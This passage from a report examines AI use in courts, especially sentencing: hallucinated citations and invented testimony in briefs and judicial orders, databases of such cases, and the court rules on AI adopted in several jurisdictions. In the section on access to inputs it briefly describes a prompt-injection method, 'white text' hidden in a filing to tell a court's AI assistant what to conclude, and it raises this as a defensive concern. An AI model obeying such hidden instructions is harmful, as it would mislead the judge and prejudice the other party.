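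Grassley complained that Neals's replacement opinion didn't mention the withdrawn one. Neals correctly replied that it did, in a footnote. The footnote says that the court had "inadvertently issued a preliminary draft opinion", but doesn't mention ChatGPT.

Lawyers face a tougher standard than judges. In another case in Wingate's court, a magistrate judge ordered a lawyer to explain under oath how citations to non-existent authorities got into a brief. Wingate and Neals gave their explanations in unsworn letters, and only after the chairman of a Senate committee asked for them. Someone serving a prison sentence can't rely on a senator to ask a judge for an explanation.

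Scott Schlegel, a Louisiana appeal judge who has helped write AI guidelines for the judiciary, told the ABA Journal that judges' mistakes worry him more than lawyers'. He said a court can penalise a lawyer or throw out a filing, but a judge's mistake "becomes the law".

### An order with two invented cases

A judge can also sign an order containing AI errors even if no one in chambers uses AI. In many American trial courts, the winning side's lawyer drafts the order and the judge signs it. This seems to have happened in the Georgia divorce case appealed in *Shahid v. Esaam* (Watkins, 2025).

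A wife asked a trial court to reopen her divorce because her husband had notified her only by publishing a notice, and she said he hadn't tried hard enough to find her. The trial judge refused in an order that relied on two cases that don't exist. The husband's lawyer had cited both in an earlier filing, and the order bore signs that the lawyer had prepared it. Of the 15 case citations in the lawyer's brief on appeal, seven were to invented cases and four were to real cases that were irrelevant to the point.

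The appeals court cancelled the order, told the trial court to hold a new hearing, and fined the lawyer $2,500, the maximum allowed. It did not determine who had put the fake cases in the order, and it only suspected that AI was involved.

The wife had no transcript of the hearing. Without one, Georgia's appeal courts normally presume that the trial judge followed the law, and the appeal usually fails. The two fake cases in the order rebutted this presumption, and the court said the order's obvious defect prevented any meaningful review. If the order had reached the same conclusion by equally poor reasoning but cited real cases, or none, the wife might well have lost because of the presumption.

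The same thing could happen at sentencing whenever a judge adopts text that someone else prepared. A prosecutor's memorandum might misstate what an earlier case allows, and the judge might repeat the error when giving reasons. Of the people in court, only the defence lawyer has a strong incentive to check the memorandum.

### Invented testimony in a murder appeal

Sometimes the defence lawyer introduces the error. Oscar Sandoval received a life sentence in New Mexico in 2025 for murdering the mother of his children. His appeal lawyer gave ChatGPT a computer-generated transcript and other case materials, expecting what he called "a bulletproof summary". The Straits Times' *ChatGPT invented fake police testimony in murder appeal* reports that the lawyer's brief contained false testimony from invented witnesses. It apparently included made-up statements that the gunman wore dark trousers and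 a white shirt.

On 9 September 2026 the state's Supreme Court held the lawyer in contempt, fined him $5,000 and referred him for discipline. He said he had made an honest mistake and hadn't understood how much AI could invent. A public defender has taken over the appeal, which is still pending.

Sandoval had more at stake than his lawyer, though most reports of such cases dwell on the lawyer's embarrassment. He must wait while a new lawyer learns the case, and the court has good reason to distrust the first account it got of his trial. If nobody had noticed the false information, the court might have considered evidence that no jury heard when deciding his appeal. In *Townsend*, the defendant had no lawyer to correct the false information behind his sentence, whereas Sandoval's own lawyer supplied the false information.

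Specialised legal research tools hallucinate too. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites *United States v. Farris*, a 2026 federal appeals ruling, as an example.

### What 2,184 cases can't show

Damien Charlotin, a law lecturer and researcher in Paris, keeps the main public list of court decisions about material hallucinated by AI. His list, *AI Hallucination Cases*, goes back to a 2023 New York case in which lawyers cited opinions that ChatGPT had invented. It had 712 cases at the end of 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025). By 10 October 2026 it had roughly tripled to 2,184, of which 1,492 were American, according to Vaquill, a legal software vendor.

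These numbers show that the problem is common enough to burden courts. They can't show how often AI gets the law wrong in legal documents. An error reaches the list only if someone notices it, a court writes a decision that deals with it, and Charlotin learns of the decision. In other words:

listed cases = AI-assisted documents × share with an invention × share of those that lead to a listed decision

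Only the number of listed cases is known, and 1,492 of them are American. Suppose, for illustration, that Americans had filed a million AI-assisted court documents. The listed cases would then be about 0.15% of that total. If half of all documents containing invented material led to a listed decision, about 0.3% of the million would contain some. If only one in a hundred did, the share would be about 15%. The list is therefore consistent with either a minor problem or a disastrous one.

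The growth of the list is just as hard to interpret. More people use AI than in 2025, and judges and opposing lawyers now look for fake citations, so the list could grow even while the tools improve. Charlotin warns, in a note quoted by beSpacific's *AI Hallucination Cases*, that the full set of fake citations is "necessarily wider" than his list. A researcher at Stanford CIS analysed the American lawyers on it, but new cases appeared so fast that the sample was out of date almost at once.

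The evidence on judges' own errors is even thinner. Charlotin's list mostly covers litigants' filings. The Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts (2025) told Grassley that it doesn't systematically track nationally how judges respond to filings suspected of containing AI errors. Persuading judges to report their own AI errors would presumably be harder.

Whether errors are caught also depends on who is reading. The faulty orders in New Jersey and Mississippi went to a drug company's lawyers and a state's lawyers, who had both the money and the motive to check every line. One judge in the survey, with a caseload of 3,500 to 5,500, reported being unlikely to spot invented cases in a brief unless the other side pointed them out. A public defender may be similarly unlikely to spot them in a judge's order. Federal judges also give most of their reasons for a sentence aloud, often without citing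 any case, so there may be no citations to check.

Courts could measure the rate of false citations by checking a random sample of orders, including those nobody has complained about. If checkers went through 300 orders and found no invented authority or evidence, the true rate would very probably be below 1%. The check would take people with legal training a few weeks, and courts would learn more about the rate from it than from adding another thousand entries to a list of people who were caught.

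### Errors in the reasoning

Such an audit would miss the errors that matter most for reasoned judgment. An invented case is easy to prove because a database search for the citation finds nothing. That is why nearly every known failure involves a fake case, quotation or witness. These errors may be the easiest to catch without being the most common.

Suppose an AI assistant drafts the reasons for a burglar's three-year sentence. Every case it cites is real and every quotation is accurate, but the draft gives little weight to his two years of steady work because the prosecutor's memorandum did. No legal database can detect this. The defence lawyer may think the judge was unmoved by the employment, and an appeal court would probably agree, because it gives sentencing judges wide discretion. Even the judge might not notice, since many judges do give steady work little weight.

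Omissions are worse, because the reader has nothing to disagree with. Rodriguez gave the example of uploading all the evidence in an age discrimination case and asking the tool to identify statements that appear discriminatory. He could check each statement it found against the transcript in a minute or two, but to check for statements it missed, he would have to read everything, which is the work he was trying to avoid. If the tool is good, that risk may be acceptable in a large civil case, where the plaintiff's lawyer will have pointed to the best statements anyway. The equivalent at sentencing would be asking for anything in the file that counts in the defendant's favour. Poorly represented defendants would benefit most from that search, but omissions in their cases are also the least likely to be noticed.

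Several judges in the survey recognized the problem on their own. One already worries about glossing over some nuance in a clerk's work that the judge would have caught by doing the work personally, and believes that AI multiplies this risk. Another thought AI might be useful for proposing other legal conclusions, but only after chambers had reached its own. Rodriguez also reaches his own conclusion before he has AI draft a ruling.

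## Rules for judges and how well the evidence supports them

Judge Rodriguez decides a case before he has AI draft the ruling, but that is a personal habit. Courts and legislatures are now writing rules for judges who use AI, most of which concern language models. Older law, such as *Loomis*, still mainly governs risk scores at sentencing.

### What the main texts require

The U.S. judiciary hasn't published the guidance that covers federal sentencing judges, so outsiders know about it mainly from a letter that court administrators sent to Senator Grassley after the Neals and Wingate orders. A task force of judges, court executives and staff wrote the guidance as a temporary measure, and federal courts received it on 31 July 2025. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Releases Judges’ Responses Owning Up to AI Use* quotes the letter as allowing "the use of and experimentation with AI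 tools". Under the guidance, users should also consider whether to disclose that they used AI. InternetUA's *Судова система США готує нові правила використання ШІ* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of a Reuters report, adds that judges should not delegate core judicial functions to AI and should check its output themselves.

Nothing had replaced this guidance by September 2026. Sidney Thomas, the appeals judge who leads the task force, said it had identified more than 60 issues and further work could appear within a year. Overley (2026), in *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest*, reports that officials are close to shelving formal rulemaking on AI, partly because they can't agree on how to define it.

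California has a public rule on generative AI in its courts, Rule 10.430, which the state's Judicial Council approved in July 2025. The rule lets each court either adopt the technology or ban it (Clough, 2025, *California Courts Set AI Rules Allowing Flexibility For Judges*). A court that allows it must have a written policy that keeps confidential information out of public systems, requires reasonable steps to verify output, and requires a label on any public document that AI produced entirely. The rule covers judges only when they are doing something other than deciding cases. A separate standard, 10.80, covers deciding cases, but it is advisory and describes what judges "should" do.

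New York's interim policy has been in force since October 2025. Judges and staff may use only approved AI programs, and they must take training and review the output, according to the Advisory Committee on Artificial Intelligence's *Annual Report to the Chief Judge and Chief Administrative Judge* (2025).

In England and Wales, the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Guidance for Judicial Office Holders* (2025) holds judges personally responsible for anything that appears in their name and requires them to read the underlying documents. It lists summarising as a useful task but advises against using AI for legal research, except to remind judges of material they would already recognise as correct. On 9 October 2026 the judiciary added a *Position Statement on the Judicial use of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), which describes its approach as "cautious but positive".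 Legal Cheek's *Judiciary gives AI cautious thumbs-up (but draws line at robot judges)* (2026) reports the statement's central restriction, that AI may neither decide a case nor "displace judicial reasoning, analysis or discretion". A single steering group will oversee every new tool and pilot.

The European Union regulates the tools themselves. Its AI Act classifies a system as high-risk if it is meant to help a court research and interpret facts and law, or apply the law to particular facts. Purely administrative uses, such as removing names from judgments, are not high-risk. Vendors of high-risk systems will have to test them for accuracy and design them so that people can oversee them, and the courts that use them will have to keep logs. These duties were due to start in August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, postponed them to 2 December 2027.

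The Act also has an exception for systems that only do preparatory work and pose no significant risk. A vendor might claim it for a tool that writes bench memos, though a memo that weighs the facts of a case looks like more than preparation. Simple risk scores could fall outside the Act because a points table arguably isn't AI under its definition. The Act already bans tools that predict a person's crimes solely from profiling or personality traits. *JudgeGPT* (Ferrari, Narang and Chien, 2025), an article unrelated to the Pakistani tool of the same name, reports that Brazil's court rules contain a similar ban on predicting recidivism from personality traits.

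UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education and culture, published guidelines for courts in December 2025. Their fifteen principles include human oversight, transparency and the ability to audit AI systems. The guidelines are advisory, so a defendant can't appeal on the grounds that a judge ignored them.

### ChatGPT in a Colombian health case

The ruling that deals most directly with due process comes from Colombia. A mother sued a health insurer to exempt her autistic son from treatment fees. She won, and the insurer appealed. In January 2023 an appeal judge in Cartagena upheld the decision and included in his judgment four questions he had asked ChatGPT, with its answers. One question was whether an autistic child is exempt from therapy fees, and ChatGPT answered yes.

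Colombia's Constitutional Court reviewed the case in ruling T-323 of 2024. It had to decide whether the judgment given to the family and the insurer, including its reasons, came from the judge or from a machine. It found no breach of due process, because the judge had reached and justified his decision before he consulted ChatGPT. The court held that such tools can't replace a judge in weighing evidence, giving reasons or deciding, but it did not ban them.

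The court also set a dozen criteria for judges who use AI. Transparency is the most important for a defendant. It requires the judge to show clearly what the tool contributed and where that appears in the decision, so that people can contest it. Judges must also understand the tool, be able to explain why they needed it, verify its answers and protect private data. Anyone affected must be able to get a human to review the result. The court ordered the judiciary's governing council to write a guide for judges, which the council adopted in December 2024.

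The court's test places the judge's decision before the machine's text, as Rodriguez does. The test is good but hard to apply, because a reviewing court has little evidence beyond the written judgment and the judge's own account. Here the judge had volunteered the transcript, but a judge who consulted ChatGPT before deciding and hid it would have produced a judgment that looked more independent.

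### Written warnings

The *Loomis* cautions are meant to stop judges from trusting COMPAS too much, and the English guidance is meant to do the same for chatbots, noting that wrong answers "are not infrequent". Neither gives judges an error rate or identifies the kinds of case in which the tools perform worst.

In Wisconsin, a defendant can object if the presentence report leaves out the cautions, but the court upheld Loomis's own sentence without them. English litigants have even less to enforce, because the guidance creates no right of appeal. When a member of the House of Lords asked what safeguards existed, the minister replied that the independent judiciary has its own policies, according to Parallel Parliament's *Courts* (2025).

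No study appears to have tested whether the Wisconsin cautions change sentences. The closest attempt for language models is the Pakistani trial, which planned to warn some judges about hallucination but reported results only for the assistant and the training. Researchers could easily test the Wisconsin cautions by giving judges written cases. One group would read the present cautions, and another would read that 35% of people with the defendant's score were rearrested. If the number changed sentences and the cautions didn't, courts would know how to rewrite the cautions.

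### Access to the model and its inputs

Access to a tool's workings helps a defendant who can see the output but can't show it is wrong. Defendants can ask a court to order disclosure, and legislatures can require it, as Idaho's did. But as of March 2026, American defendants often could not examine the logic of the tools used to score them, according to the University of Oxford's atlas.

A defendant needs to see the weights behind a risk score, but publishing a language model's weights would be useless to a defence lawyer, because there are billions of them and no one can read a reason off them. The lawyer needs the judge's question, the documents the judge or clerk uploaded, the version of the model and its answer. One reason the documents matter is that they may contain "white text", which the English guidance warns judges about. This is text with instructions that a party hides in a filing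 so that a computer can read them but a person can't. A prosecutor or defence lawyer could in principle use it to tell the court's assistant what to conclude. The other side could find the hidden text only if it knew that the court had given that file to an assistant.

The AI Act will require courts to keep any logs they control from high-risk systems for at least six months, but many appeals take longer than that. The Act also gives people a right to an explanation of a high-risk system's role in a decision that seriously affects them, which may be more useful than the logs.

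No controlled trial has compared defendants who got access with defendants who didn't. The only evidence is that access can expose mistakes, as it did when Glenn Rodríguez compared his COMPAS form with those of other prisoners.

### Local validation

A tool that works in one place can fail in another, and a judge can't detect this from individual cases. Local validation means checking the tool on a court's own population or, for a research assistant, on the kinds of legal question the court handles. The agencies and courts that hold the records are best placed to do this. A defendant can force them to do it only by relying on a statute, as Jeffrey Ewert did in Canada. Under the AI Act, regulators will be able to act against a vendor whose high-risk tool doesn't meet the accuracy requirements, but they may not interfere with judges acting in their judicial role.

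Local validation has better evidence behind it than the other safeguards, at least for risk scores. In Pennington County, for example, it exposed weaknesses in the Public Safety Assessment (PSA) that judges there could hardly have noticed on their own. Courts need to know about such weaknesses to correct them, but nobody has shown that courts give better sentences after a validation study.

Courts mostly check AI research assistants for security. In New York, approval means that a program is "safe to use from a technological standpoint", not that it suits a particular task. The state's first list of approved programs included ChatGPT, although the policy treats general-purpose programs as unsuitable for legal research. More than 200 judges and staff tried Microsoft's Copilot Chat, and most liked it, but people can like a tool without noticing its errors. In Law360's *As Judicial AI Use Gains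 Steam, Training Lags*, Judge Rodriguez calls courts "woefully deficient" at vetting AI tools and training judges to use them.

A useful test could be fairly small. Suppose a court gives an AI assistant 100 sentencing questions that its judges have already answered, and finds five wrong answers. The true error rate on such questions is then probably between 2% and 11%. That range is wide, but a judge would learn more from it than from any of the current rules. The court would have to repeat the test whenever the vendor changed the model.

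### Telling the parties

Disclosure is the safeguard on which the rules disagree most.

| Rule | Must a judge disclose using AI to decide a case? |
|---|---|
| U.S. federal interim guidance | No, but users should consider it |
| California's standard for deciding cases | No, but judges should consider it for content the public will see |
| England and Wales | No general duty |
| Colombia, T-323 | Yes, including what the tool contributed and where |
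| EU AI Act, from December 2027 | The court must tell people if a high-risk system helped decide about them |

The case for disclosure starts from *Gardner*. A defendant who doesn't know that an assistant summarised his file can't point out that it missed his two years of steady work. Disclosure would also give him a reason to check the judge's authorities more closely. Browning (2025), a retired Texas appeals judge, argues more broadly in *The Dawn of the “AI Judge”?* that using AI to research and draft opinions could erode public confidence in the courts, and that judges should respond by being open about their use of it.

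Judges already expect this openness from lawyers. A federal judge in Texas, Brantley Starr, began the trend in 2023 by requiring lawyers to certify either that AI had drafted no part of a filing or that a person had checked what it drafted. Browning reports that more than sixty other judges had adopted AI orders or rules by early 2025, and that many of these require disclosure. It is awkward for a judge to require a certificate from the defence without providing one.

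The main argument against disclosure is that judges need privacy to think. A judge may try out a harsh sentence in a conversation with a clerk and then reject it, and few would do so if the conversation became public. The same applies to questions a judge asks an AI system. Judges also do not tell the parties which paragraphs a clerk wrote. The English guidance applies this reasoning to AI, since judges there have no general duty to describe the research or preparation behind a judgment.

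There are also practical objections. Common research tools now have AI built in, so a strict disclosure rule would put the same notice on nearly every order, and lawyers would stop reading it. Losing parties might appeal over the use of AI even when nothing was wrong with the decision. Some judges would probably not disclose their use of AI, and a defendant who doesn't know about it can hardly enforce the rule.

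An AI assistant resembles both a law clerk and an outside expert, so the comparison with clerks only partly holds. The American Bar Association's model code of judicial conduct lets judges consult court staff in private, but only if the judge still decides the case personally and tries to avoid receiving facts from outside the record. Under the code, a judge who wants written advice from an outside legal expert must notify the parties and give them a chance to respond. An AI assistant works inside chambers like a clerk, but an outside company built it, it may bring in material that neither side has seen, and it owes the court no duty. Judges had little guidance on which comparison to use, as only two judicial ethics opinions on AI existed by spring 2025, according to Browning.

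In October 2026, the Civil Justice Council, an English body that advises on civil procedure, published a report on using AI to prepare court documents. Gowling WLG's *AI In Court* (2026) notes that the report did not cover judges' own use of AI. The council rejected a general requirement that lawyers declare their use of AI because they already answer for what they file. But according to the Society for Computers and Law's *CJC issues final report on using AI to prepare court documents*, it wants witnesses to declare that AI neither generated nor influenced the substance of their statements, and experts to declare any use of AI that generated or influenced the substance of their evidence. Witnesses should give their own evidence, and the other side must be able to test what experts say.

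A judge's reasons resemble the evidence of witnesses and experts because they are supposed to be the judge's own and an appeal court has to be able to test them. That is a reason to treat judges more like witnesses and experts than like lawyers, although the English guidance treats them like lawyers.

Judges can resolve most of the conflict by disclosing the material and keeping their deliberations private. Federal courts can already show the defence the facts in a presentence report while withholding the officer's recommended sentence. Similarly, a judge could tell both sides about any authority or fact that an assistant supplied and neither party had raised, and give them a few days to answer. The judge's questions, discarded drafts and second thoughts would remain private. If an assistant summarised the file, the defence should see the summary, because the defence is most likely to notice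 what it left out.

This compromise wouldn't reveal how far an assistant's draft shaped the judge's thinking, and it would still depend on judges' honesty. But it would give the defendant something specific to answer, unlike a notice that the court used AI.

No study has tested whether disclosure helps parties catch errors. Researchers have instead asked the public about judges who use AI. Ferrari, Narang and Chien cite a 2025 study by Anna Fine, Emily Berthelot and Shawn Marsh, in which black participants rated legitimacy and procedural fairness notably higher than white and Hispanic participants when AI was involved in a decision. So disclosure may not damage everyone's trust. But public approval would not correct a false summary, and a defendant could trust a court that had relied on one to sentence him.

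### Checking sources

Checking sources catches invented cases and, if the checker reads the cases, real ones that don't support the point. It is the easiest of these safeguards to enforce, because anyone with a legal database can repeat the check. In March 2026, in *Campos v. Munoz*, a California appeal court reprimanded a trial judge for signing an order without checking the citations the parties had submitted. Saxena (2026) reports this in *U.S. Courts Navigate Internal AI Adoption as Caseloads Surge*, based on a conference talk by a San Diego judge. The judge interpreted the ruling as notice that judges can face discipline for signing AI-generated work without checking it.

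Confirming that a cited case exists won't catch a false quotation from it. In another case described in the same talk, a lawyer's AI tool cited real cases but invented quotations from them. The federal appeals court threw out the result and appointed a new lawyer for the defendant. Bloomberg Government reports that Judge Rodriguez requires his staff to check all AI-generated content in Westlaw or Lexis. That should catch a false quotation if somebody then opens the case.

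The English duty to read the underlying documents is stricter and is the only one of these rules that deals properly with omissions. But it removes much of the reason for using a summary. Rodriguez estimates that AI could have cut the time to issue a checked ruling in his voting-law case from ten months to two. Nobody has measured how much of that saving would remain if the judge also read every page. Litigants also cannot enforce the duty, because a judge who has read only the summary may write the same judgment as one who has read everything.

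Liu and colleagues tested software that looks for faulty citations, with mixed results. No study appears to have measured how many planted errors clerks or judges find under the rules courts use.

### A human makes the decision

Almost every rule requires a person to make the decision. The American guidance tells judges not to delegate core judicial functions, New York forbids using AI as a substitute for human judgment, and the preamble to the EU's AI Act treats the final decision as a human activity. India's Gujarat High Court bars AI from sentencing and from drafting orders but, according to Deccan Herald's *Justice in the time of algorithms*, permits "support in drafting". A busy judge could interpret that phrase very broadly.

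A simple requirement that a judge approve every sentence prevents one clear failure, a sentence issued without any judge's approval. An appeal court can enforce the requirement in that extreme case, for example if staff issue a machine's draft without the judge's knowledge. But a judge can satisfy it by signing. The judge makes the final decision whether they chose the sentence before reading the draft or just found nothing wrong with the draft, and the signature doesn't show which happened.

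Counting how often judges reject the machine's drafts doesn't settle the matter either. Suppose an assistant drafts 100 orders, of which 90 are right and 10 are wrong, and two judges review them:

| | Correct drafts accepted | Wrong drafts accepted | Drafts rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| First judge | 88 of 90 | 2 of 10 | 10 |
| Second judge | 82 of 90 | 8 of 10 | 10 |

Both judges rejected ten drafts, so they look equally independent in the court's statistics. The first caught eight of the ten errors. The second caught only two and rejected eight good drafts, and would have made fewer mistakes by signing everything. An auditor could tell the two judges apart only by knowing which drafts were wrong, which is why an experiment with planted errors would be valuable. It would measure how well judges catch errors, which is imperfect evidence of independent judgment because a judge can think hard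 about a draft and still get it wrong, but it is much better evidence than a signature.

Judges also need time to check AI outputs. Saxena reports that some American judges handle more than 100 cases in a morning. In a four-hour morning, that leaves less than two and a half minutes for each case, including the hearing. The English position statement requires the judge to review, verify and approve every AI output. A judge with that caseload could approve the outputs but would hardly have time to review and verify them.

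The AI Act comes closer to addressing the problem because it mentions automation bias. The people who oversee a high-risk system must be able to stay aware of this bias and to disregard the system's output. But this guarantees only the ability to override the system, which the judge in Loomis already had. The English ban on displacing judicial reasoning addresses the problem more directly, but nobody has explained how a court would find out that a judge had broken it.

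Sir Colin Birss, the judge behind the English position statement, said after using ChatGPT for part of a judgment in 2023 that he "knew the answer and could recognise an answer as being acceptable". His standard describes independent judgment well, and it limits judges to using the tool for questions they could have answered alone. Under it, a judge could not ask an assistant how an unfamiliar repeat-offender law treats an old burglary conviction unless the judge then did the research as well.

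### Reasons for following or overriding advice

Judges could also be required to explain what they did with a tool's advice. This would address influence that doesn't appear in the record, which neither Loomis nor Malenchik could prove. Appeal courts could enforce this duty without new powers because they already review judges' reasons. *Loomis* already imposes part of it, and Justice Abrahamson would have required more.

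Judges should have to give reasons both when they follow a tool and when they override it. Virginia's judges had to explain diverting someone the tool had not recommended for diversion, but not jailing that person, which may have contributed to the jump in sentences at the cutoff. Requiring reasons only for overriding a tool makes following it the easy choice, while requiring them only for following it would encourage judges to ignore good advice.

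Judges could still respond with stock phrases, which a language model could easily supply. A useful reason would have to mention something specific to the defendant. "I have considered the score together with all relevant factors" could appear in any sentencing decision. A lawyer can dispute a more specific reason, such as "I accept the high-risk rating because he broke his probation twice last year, and I give no weight to the part that comes from his age", provided the judge knows how much of the score comes from age. For COMPAS, a judge would need access to the weights to know this.

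No experiment has tested whether having to give such reasons makes judges more careful or just makes them write more. A state about to introduce a risk score could test this by choosing half of its courts at random and requiring judges there to give reasons whether they follow the score or depart from it. If the requirement makes judges more careful, defendants just above and just below a cutoff should get more similar sentences in those courts than in the rest.
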